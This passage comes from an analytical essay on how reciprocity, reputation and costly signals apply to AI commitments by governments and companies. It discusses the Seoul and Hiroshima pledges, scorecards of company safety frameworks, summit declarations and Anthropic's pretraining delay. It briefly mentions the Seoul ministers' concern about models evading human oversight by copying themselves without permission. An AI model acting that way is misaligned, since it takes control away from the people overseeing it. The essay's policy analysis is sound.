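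An institution can combine the two forms, which Keohane regarded as a way to get some of the benefits of each. Under GATT, for example, the main traders in a product bargained over matched tariff cuts. The most-favoured-nation rule then required each of them to offer the same lower tariff to all members, including those that had conceded nothing. Specific reciprocity gave the main traders a reason to cut tariffs, and diffuse reciprocity extended the cuts to other members without a separate bargain for every pair. When free riding became a concern in the 1970s, governments returned partly to specific reciprocity. They wrote a code on subsidies, and the United States gave some of the code's benefits only to countries that accepted its obligations. The International Network could respond to free riders similarly, by publishing its general guidance but sharing detailed results only with members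 that had helped to produce them.

The length of the trade truce between Washington and Beijing roughly indicates whether their exchanges are becoming less strict, because partners who are gaining confidence can usually wait longer for a concession to be returned. The truce of May 2025 was for 90 days. The two governments renewed it for another 90 days and then for a year, but in September 2026 they extended it by only two months. They may have chosen two months simply to reach the Miami summit, where they can negotiate a longer extension.

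## Reputation for keeping AI commitments

Reciprocity relies on the victim of a broken promise to punish the violator, while reputation also affects how other states treat the violator. If the United States broke an AI agreement with China, Japan would lose nothing, but it might ask for stricter terms before signing a similar agreement with the United States. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, distinguish retaliation, which comes from the victim soon after a violation, from a loss of reputation, which happens when other states lower their estimate of the violator's reliability.

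If a government makes a clear promise and other states can see what it does, they can judge whether it kept the promise. They then revise their opinion of its reliability, and that opinion affects the deals they offer it later. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) describes how a government with a good record can win larger concessions in return for its promises, because other states find them more credible.

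### What observers learn from one promise

Suppose observers think there is a 70 percent chance that a state is reliable. Reliable states keep a hard promise 95 percent of the time, and unreliable ones keep it half the time. Out of 1,000 such states, 35 of the 700 reliable ones and 150 of the 300 unreliable ones would break the promise. Only 35 of the 185 violators are reliable, so after one violation observers should lower their estimate from 70 percent to about 19 percent.

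Keeping the promise would have raised the estimate only to 0.82. A state that breaks one hard promise must then keep four in a row to regain its original reputation.

The lower estimate makes the state a less attractive partner. Before the violation, observers expect it to keep its next hard promise about 82 percent of the time, and afterward about 59 percent. For a partner, the value of signing the testing agreement from the earlier sections with this state falls from 2.45 to 1.76, while staying out is still worth 1. If the partner's costs of negotiating and monitoring are 1, it would have signed before the violation but won't sign now. If they are 0.5, it will still sign, and the violator loses nothing unless the partner demands better terms.

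A state doesn't improve its reputation by keeping a promise that any state would keep. If reliable and unreliable states both keep a promise 99 percent of the time, the estimate stays at 0.70 whatever the state does. Guzman gives the example of a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Complying wouldn't improve either state's reputation, because neither was going to invade. Some violations don't affect reputation either. If a civil war keeps a government's environmental inspectors out of part of the country, everyone expects it to miss its targets there.

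In Guzman's model, other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply even when complying requires a fairly large sacrifice, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only when the sacrifice is small. Observers therefore learn most from promises that require a sacrifice between those two levels. A promise to test AI models is informative if testing delays a profitable release by two months, but not if the developer would have run the same tests anyway.

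Observers also have to see the violation. If half of all violations stay hidden, a clean record raises the estimate from 0.70 to only 0.75, because some states with clean records cheated without anyone noticing. When a violation becomes public, the accused government can still dispute what it means. Morse and Pratt (2019) studied how Sweden and Israel responded to accusations of violating the rules against torture. In their account, governments first deny the violation or call it an accident, then play down its seriousness or promise again to follow the rules. The first defence would be easy to use after an AI "incident", because Washington and Beijing have not defined the term.

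### One reputation or several?

Linking several issues in one institution can increase what a state loses by cheating. In the testing agreement, a state gains 2 by cheating once. Suppose the resulting distrust reduces its gains by 0.5 in each later deal it affects. If it affects only the next testing agreement, the state still benefits from cheating. If the same institution also handles incident reports, technical standards, computing power and trade, and partners become more cautious in all five areas, the state loses 2.5 and does better by keeping its word.

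Downs and Jones doubt that partners react this way. They imagine a family that hires a teenager to build a website, and he does it badly. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, the family may not trust him to look after the house either. If they have known him for years and he has always done his chores, they will conclude only that he is a poor programmer. Most states have long records, so one violation should change expectations only about similar agreements.

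They call another agreement "similar" to the broken one if complying with both gets harder or easier for the same reasons, and if the violator values the other agreement no more. A government that secretly released an untested model for fear of falling behind might also break a limit on computing power, because the same fear would tempt it. The violation would be much weaker evidence about whether the government would repay its loans.

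As evidence, Downs and Jones point out that states keep some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others, which would be odd if every violation damaged every relationship. They write that examples of a violation in one area ruining a state's reputation in all the others are "virtually nonexistent" in the literature. Governments do sometimes punish a violation in an unrelated area, as when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspections, but Downs and Jones call this coercion rather than a loss of trust. They suggest telling the two apart by where a government cuts back cooperation. A government that has lost trust in a partner cuts back where another violation would hurt itself most, while one that wants to coerce the partner cuts back where that will hurt the partner most.

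Guzman accepts that states may have several reputations but thinks the theory still holds. A government with a good reputation in trade and a bad one in environmental policy still has a reason to protect the good one. He claims only that reputation matters at the margin, so a strong enough temptation will outweigh it. In a later book he compared the effect of a violation to ripples on a lake, which are strongest at the point of impact and weaken with distance.

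Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, replies that breaking an agreement in one area may even improve a state's reputation in another. If a Green party wins an election and breaks a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, other governments may trust the country more on the environment.

Brewster's main objection is that governments decide whether to comply, while the state bears most of the harm from a violation. Suppose a violation gains a country 2, but the country then loses 0.5 a year for ten years. The country loses 3 overall, but a government that expects to leave office in two years bears only 1 of the later losses, so it gains 1. The next government can also repair some of the damage simply because it is a different government. In Brewster's example, if other governments blamed the US detention camp at Guantanamo Bay on President George W. Bush's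 policies, a new president could restore the country's reputation fairly easily. If they blamed the power that the American system gives any president in wartime, an election would not help much. Governments negotiating with the United States over AI also have to judge whether its conduct depends on the president or the system, since a new administration can drop its predecessor's AI policy within days.

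Brewster also doubts that exclusion works for problems that affect everyone. Shutting a country out of climate agreements because it missed its emissions targets would only harm the climate. Similarly, if the United States or China broke an agreement on testing AI, excluding it from the next one would leave many of the most powerful models untested. Its partners would probably let it back in, and it would know that in advance.

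Her last criticism is that no observation can prove scholars wrong if they credit reputation whenever a state complies and say that other interests outweighed it whenever a state doesn't. Testing the theory requires finding specific deals that a violator lost because others no longer trusted it.

### The White House pledges

AI companies have made more specific promises than most governments, and several groups have scored their conduct. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and publishing what their systems can do. No company withdrew its commitments when President Biden's executive order on AI ended.

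In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored all the items separately, agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

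Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17 percent. But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. The companies' pledge to protect the weights did not require them to publish how they did it, and the White House had set up no system for monitoring the pledges. Outsiders therefore could not see enough of what the companies did on this commitment to update their beliefs much in either direction.

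The highest scores are also hard to interpret, because they were for promises that were easy to keep. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, while those that signed in September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, a government can learn from the scores which companies already had these practices, but little about which would honor a promise that became hard to keep.

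### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company had to state in its framework at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and what the company would do then. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. They also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they explained why in public.

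Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released theirs before the summit, so this part of the promise was easy for them. When first posted two days before the Paris summit, METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named five more signatories: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks companies' promises, judged that most of the original sixteen had missed some part of the commitment.

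Four more companies later joined the commitments, and by late 2025 twelve of the twenty had published. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having broken their promise, including all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). METR judges two of the eight slightly less harshly, because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

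A framework can meet the deadline and still promise very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best passage on each point from the others would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not due only to an unrealistic standard. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. (Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, which came third.)

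These scores measure only what companies promised, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to judge what they did. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action against AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls.

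| Company | White House pledges, evidence to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework published | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Before Seoul | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Before Seoul | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Before Seoul | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | By the Paris summit | 21% | D+ |
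| Microsoft | 73% | By the Paris summit | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | By the Paris summit | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | By the Paris summit | 16% | F |
| Nvidia | 50% | By late 2025 | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | By late 2025 | 8% | Not graded |
| Inflection AI | 37% | Not by late 2025 | None to score | Not graded |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not by late 2025 | None to score | F |
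| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Did not sign | Not by late 2025 | None to score | D− |

The columns measure different things but rank the companies in roughly the same order. One possible explanation is that some companies are generally more reliable. Another is that the largest developers have more staff to write safety documents, since all three assessments reward publishing them. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish full frameworks, more than a year after the deadline.

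xAI is the clearest case of a company that published a framework and then departed from it. It had promised to share the results of its safety evaluations, but released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without the usual document reporting them. A draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final version, released that August, left the limits out. Yet that November the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", in an assessment that relied partly on companies' own survey answers. Observers who trusted the survey and observers who looked for the missing document would have reached opposite conclusions about the same company.

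### When everyone weakens the promise

The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. This is the most important change since Seoul. Some companies made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The graders said these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

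The companies' reputations may have suffered less than this suggests. The Seoul text let them revise their approach if they gave reasons, so a revision is not clearly a violation. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions often came without a record of changes or a justification, so outsiders couldn't tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Suppose observers are initially 70 percent confident that a company is reliable. They think a reliable company would weaken its pledge 40 percent of the time under this much competition, and an unreliable one 50 percent. Seeing the company weaken its pledge would lower their confidence only to about 65 percent.

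Weakening their pledges together also protects the four companies from losing business to each other. A customer or government that lost trust in one company as a result could not get a firmer pledge from the other three.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other leading companies, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Neither has specified what would trigger the pause or who would decide. The new position may be more realistic, because a company that stops alone can fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. But it replaces a promise that outsiders could have tested with one they cannot test until the competitors agree, so until then it can do little to help or harm either company's reputation.

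### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has a regular reporting system, which the Seoul commitments lack. In 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD to find ways to "monitor" how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In February 2025 the OECD launched the resulting questionnaire, which is based on the code's eleven actions.

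Thirteen companies committed at the launch to submit reports. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names six American ones (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese ones, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. Meta and xAI were not among the thirteen. Nineteen organisations had reported when the OECD published the first submissions, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* later gave the first-round total as 25. These organisations included telecommunications companies, consultancies and universities, so the total is a poor measure of how many leading AI developers took part. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and set a 1 September deadline for reports to enter its next review.

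The OECD does not review, screen or verify the answers before publishing them, despite the word "monitor". Each organisation is solely responsible for its own report. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* adds that a listing on the OECD's website is not an endorsement or certification.

Readers can still see which companies reported and which stopped, compare one year's answers with the next, and look for contradictions with a company's other publications. A company that says it commissions outside tests of every major model should be able to name some of the testers. But readers can't confirm that a company followed its procedures on a particular model, or learn what its staff found but left out of the report. If a careless company can write as good a report as a careful one, the reports don't help anyone tell them apart.

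Even occasional audits would make the reports more believable, as inspections do for governments' declarations, but the G7 governments have not asked companies to allow audits.

### Has anyone lost a deal over a broken AI promise?

There is no publicly known case of a company or government losing a later agreement because it broke an AI commitment. Such cases may exist, since governments seldom announce why they decided not to make an offer. The commitments are also recent, and many are too vague for anyone to prove a violation. But Brewster's criticism applies here too, because these points explain why evidence might be missing but give no reason to believe that reputation works this way.

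The best-documented loss is a contract that Anthropic forfeited with the US Department of Defense. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Department wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In Guzman's terms, the refusal was informative because keeping its commitment was expensive and a less committed company would probably have given in. The refusal may help Anthropic with customers who want similar limits, though it did not help with the Department, which wanted a supplier without them.

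Anthropic kept a costly limit on surveillance but weakened its pledge to pause training. This fits Downs and Jones's idea that one actor can have several reputations. A government could reasonably trust Anthropic's word on surveillance and still ask for more than its word on when it would stop training a model.

Public scores may put some pressure on companies even if no partner stops cooperating with them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and noted that more than half of them had answered it after showing little interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious stake in that claim, and answering a survey is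 much easier for a company than delaying a model.

A government could make reputation matter more by openly basing later deals on it. For instance, it could announce that it will not buy AI services from any company that missed the Seoul deadline. California has gone further and replaced reputation with a penalty. Its frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by writing a vaguer framework, which would also make it harder for others to judge whether the company has kept its commitments.

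## Cheap talk and costly signals in summit declarations

A government that signs a vague summit declaration, like a company that publishes a vague safety framework, gives outsiders little to hold it to. The government also gives up almost nothing by signing, so the declaration is cheap talk even if the government is sincere. Cheap talk can still be informative, but only when the speaker would not gain by lying.

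### When talk alone is informative

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) sets out two criteria for statements of intent. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once others believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. In the earlier game where A and B choose between two equally good tests, "I will use test X" meets both criteria. If B believes A, B will also use X, and A then does best by using X. If A were planning to use Y, it would want B to use Y too, so it would have no reason to say X.

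The promise "I will test my models before release" meets neither criterion in a single round of the testing agreement. If B believes A and tests its own models, A still does better by skipping the tests. A also wants B to believe the promise whether or not A plans to keep it, because A does better when B tests. When the two states expect to deal with each other for long enough, the promise can become self-committing because cheating would no longer leave A better off, but a state that planned to cheat anyway would still make the promise.

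Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when interests overlap only partly, as they often do, talk can still be informative if it is vague. Suppose only A knows how dangerous a new kind of model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. B wants its own precautions to match the danger. A wants B to take 0.1 more, because precautions slow B down. If B believed exact figures, A would overstate the danger by 0.1, so B cannot believe them.

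B can believe A, however, if A chooses between only two words. Suppose A says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. B responds with the average for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, A would like B to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so A never gains by using the wrong word. In Crawford and Sobel's standard version, where losses grow with the square of the distance from the ideal, A can convey at most two levels when the two states' ideal responses differ by 0.1. If they differed by 0.01, A could convey up to seven. If they differed by 0.25 or more, B would learn nothing from A. Vague wording in a diplomatic text may therefore be as precise as it can be while still giving the other side reason to believe it.

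### Sinking costs and tying hands

When a government's incentive to lie is too strong for others to trust its words, it has to do something that a liar would be unwilling to do. Fearon described two ways to do this in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs, which means spending resources it can't recover whatever happens later, as when it moves troops to a border. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public threat knowing that voters would punish backing down.

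Suppose a state gains 10 if others believe that it is complying with an AI agreement. A compliant state would lose 4 by admitting inspectors, because they would disrupt its laboratories and learn some of its secrets. A cheating state would lose 15, because the inspectors would also find the cheating. The table compares admitting inspectors with other acts, assuming in each case that the act would convince others that the state is complying.

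| Act | Cost to a compliant state | Cost to a cheating state | Who would do it to gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a declaration | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Funding a testing institute | 3 | 3 | Both |
| Admitting inspectors | 4 | 15 | Only the compliant state |
| Accepting a penalty of 20 for cheating, with a 60% chance of detection | 0 | 12 | Only the compliant state |

The compliant state gains a net 6 by admitting inspectors, while the cheating state would lose 5. Observers who initially saw a 25 percent chance that a state was compliant should therefore be certain of it once the state lets inspectors in. If the state only signs a declaration, their estimate should stay at 25 percent, so in practice they would not believe it. The institute doesn't help them tell compliant states from cheating ones either, even though it costs real money.

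Accepting a penalty burdens an honest state least, because it is penalized only if others accuse it falsely. But the penalty works as a signal only if cheating is likely enough to be detected. If the chance of catching a cheating state fell from 60 to 40 percent, that state would lose 8 on average and would accept the penalty too. Higher stakes also weaken a signal. If being trusted were worth 20, a cheating state would admit the inspectors and still come out 5 ahead. A signal good enough for an agreement on spam filters may therefore be too weak for one on the most dangerous models.

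In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely because they can no longer back down easily. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do, and considered this a puzzle.

### The four declarations side by side

The AI summits have produced four sets of government texts. The first is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) contains three texts, one signed by ministers and the others by leaders. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its signatories. The fourth set is the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade,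 2026).

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
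| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Characteristic verbs | "resolve" | "plan", "affirm" | "recognize", "have launched" | "take note" |
| Deadline | None | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Sum of money | None | None | None | None |
| New bodies | A research network, without details | A network of AI safety institutes | A platform for public interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs | Several voluntary platforms |
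| Follow-up | Meet again in 2024 | Next summit in France | A list of later conferences | No date or host |

Some declarations gained signatories after their summits. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, and the New Delhi total reached 91 countries and organisations within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

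The governments at Bletchley used the strongest language. They wrote "resolve" four times and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But their commitments were loose. They agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which left each government to decide when action was appropriate. The summit's more concrete results, the international scientific report and the UK's new AI Safety Institute, came outside the declaration, and the British government reported on them separately in a statement to the UK Parliament.

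The Seoul texts are the most technical. Ministers said AI models could pose severe risks if they were able, for example, to help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight by copying themselves without permission. They also planned to share datasets for testing models.

The Paris statement mostly describes projects that its signatories had already begun. EU governments approved it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). They had to extend the voting period twice, even though the statement was non-binding.

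In the New Delhi declaration, governments "take note" of other documents six times and use the word "voluntary" ten times, but they never use the word "safety". Those endorsing it included Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. Because all of these governments could accept the text, their endorsements reveal very little about any of them.

### Promises that outsiders could check

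A few of the statements were specific enough for outsiders to notice if governments didn't follow through. The Bletchley governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul that May. At Seoul, ministers expected the final version of the scientific report before the Paris summit, and the experts published it in January 2025. Leaders at Seoul also stated a "shared ambition" to develop a network of institutes, and they founded the network six months later.

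In Paris, governments welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy. The head of the International Energy Agency gave 10 April 2025 as its launch date, Climate Action reported, and the agency launched it that day. The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's dialogue and scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in August.

The promise about risk thresholds has produced the least. Ministers in Seoul planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The OECD consulted the public on such thresholds that summer, but the Paris statement contains nothing about them. Because the ministers had called it an ambition, no government broke its word. Companies made a more specific commitment at the Seoul summit, promising to publish a particular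 document by a particular date.

This pattern is roughly what Farrell and Rabin's criteria would predict. Governments kept their promises to meet, publish a report and connect their institutes, and hardly any of them would have gained by making these promises falsely. A government usually wants others to expect it at a meeting only if it plans to attend. Agreeing on a threshold is harder, because it might oblige a government to restrain its own companies. None of the four texts contains a promise to hold back a model, the kind of promise that would need a costly signal to be credible.

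### The case for soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard defence of weak agreements in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They call an arrangement hard law when its obligations are legally binding and precise, and a court or similar body has authority to interpret and apply them. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these three dimensions, and the summit declarations are weak on all three.

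Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. It is quicker to negotiate, takes away less of their freedom, and lets them learn before they commit to rules that may turn out badly. All three reasons apply to AI. A treaty that governments signed in 2023 might well have relied on a compute threshold that better algorithms have since made obsolete.

Declarations also influence what officials work on. The Bletchley Declaration made the risks of the most capable models a subject for heads of government. A civil servant who wants staff for a joint test can point to a text that a minister has signed. Such a text helps most in governments where AI safety has few supporters.

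Refusals can be more informative than signatures, because a government that declines to sign when signing has few consequences must have some reason. ThePrint noted that the United States and Britain both refused to sign in Paris, but they did so for different reasons. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, so in some respects it wanted more from the text. China's absence from the Seoul texts is also ambiguous, at least for the leaders' declaration, because the hosts had invited only a small group.

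A later signature may mean little, as the US signature in New Delhi shows. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the summit to reject centralised oversight of AI and urge other countries to build on American technology. The US could endorse the declaration without changing either position.

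Abbott and Snidal also describe how soft law can become binding. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl drew on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before the disaster. The guidelines had not made Moscow report promptly, but they gave negotiators a text to start from once governments wanted a treaty. The passages on dangerous abilities in the Seoul statement could serve the same purpose after a serious AI accident.

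Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of countries tripled and the declarations' commitments weakened. Some of this is because larger groups usually agree to weaker commitments, but the subject changed as well. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors at New Delhi discussed risks such as loss of control more urgently than ever, but the official outcome did not include these risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful about the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and wanted them to lead to binding agreements between governments.

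### Institutes, treaties and a delayed model

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner extended Fearon's distinction to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They add two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's tying hands and sunk costs. The sender bears installment costs in the future, as when a government accepts continuing checks on how its data centres use AI chips. The sender bears reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them later. For example, investing in models whose workings people can interpret may eventually lead to better products.

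Imbrie and colleagues count public policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways of tying hands. Such statements and votes tie a state's hands only if others can recognise a breach and punish it, and the summit declarations rarely meet even the first condition.

Funding a national testing institute is a sunk cost. Britain started with £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute, and Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its own. This spending is much better evidence of interest in AI risk than a signature. But a government that intended to race would also want experts who could tell it what the best models can do, so the spending is weak evidence of willingness to hold back. Renewing the budget after the institute has embarrassed a national company would be stronger evidence.

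Signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI expresses an intention to join, but ratifying it binds a government to the convention's duties. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A party must then protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when its authorities use AI, and give people remedies when AI systems violate their rights. It must also report on its measures within two years of joining, and any other party can see whether the report has arrived. None of the summit declarations includes a reporting duty.

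Ratifying the convention is much harder for some states than for others. It demands little of EU countries, because the EU's AI Act already requires much of what the convention does. The Biden administration signed it for the United States in September 2024, but ratifying it as a treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, so an American ratification would be a far stronger signal than a European one. Even that would have limited value for rivals worried about each other's most powerful models, because the convention does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, it excludes national defence, and China took no part in drafting it.

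Companies can also send costly signals. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented this and other steps as a way to show that the company believed in the laws it was proposing. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 employees also moved to safety work.

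Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay may have set Anthropic back less than that. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. If so, the announcement binds Anthropic even if the delay itself sets it back little.

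Investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei announced several other things in the same essay. But if announcing caution raises a company's share price, even a company that cares little about safety has a reason to do it.

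The delay also did little to postpone danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. The group considers this a slight underestimate. It expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. If Anthropic kept that up while AI was taking over AI research, the group estimates that it would push back one later milestone by about two weeks and another by about four. These estimates measure the effect of delays on AI progress, which is separate from their value as signals, since a delay could be expensive for the company even if it postponed danger very little.

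Another of Anthropic's steps is closer to the inspectors in the worked example. In September it granted outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and it has since begun working with them. Amodei describes their access as roughly an employee's. Granting it is riskier for a company with something to hide than for an honest one, provided that the evaluators are independent and can publish what they find. They could also determine whether the pretraining delay was real.

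### How a rival might misread the signal

Imbrie and colleagues warn that a costly signal can still convey the wrong message. Some signals are unintentional, companies and governments assess costs differently, and officials may misjudge an act if they do not understand the technology. For instance, American statements about "democratic AI" are meant to show commitment to certain values, but they may alienate partners who do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

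Beijing could easily misread Anthropic's delay. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety but also to keep its export controls, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A Chinese official could see the delay as restraint, or as a sign that Anthropic was confident enough of its lead to spend six weeks protecting its weights from Chinese theft. If Beijing assumed that Anthropic was acting for Washington, it might infer an American government policy that did not exist.

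A pause ordered by the American government would be harder to mistake for a business decision. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China before negotiating a joint slowdown. This would be a much costlier signal than anything in the summit declarations, and a government determined to win the race would be unlikely to send it. But the signal would work only if Beijing could see that the research had stopped. If Beijing suspected that the work had moved to a secret laboratory, the United States would have paused its research without reassuring China.

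## Why cooperation is easier in economic than in security matters

International institutions have a better record in trade and money than in arms. No authority stands above states in either field, so anarchy alone can't explain why security is harder, as Charles Lipson pointed out in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984). A state can also have more at stake in security matters. The United States, for example, could lose far more by pausing its AI research while China carried on in secret than by cutting a tariff and getting no cut in return.

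### What a betrayal costs and how fast it comes

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm. Lipson thought such situations were more common in economic affairs. A country that opens its market while its partner's stays closed loses some sales and jobs, but it can raise its tariffs again the next year, whereas a country that destroys its missiles while its rival hides some may lose a war.

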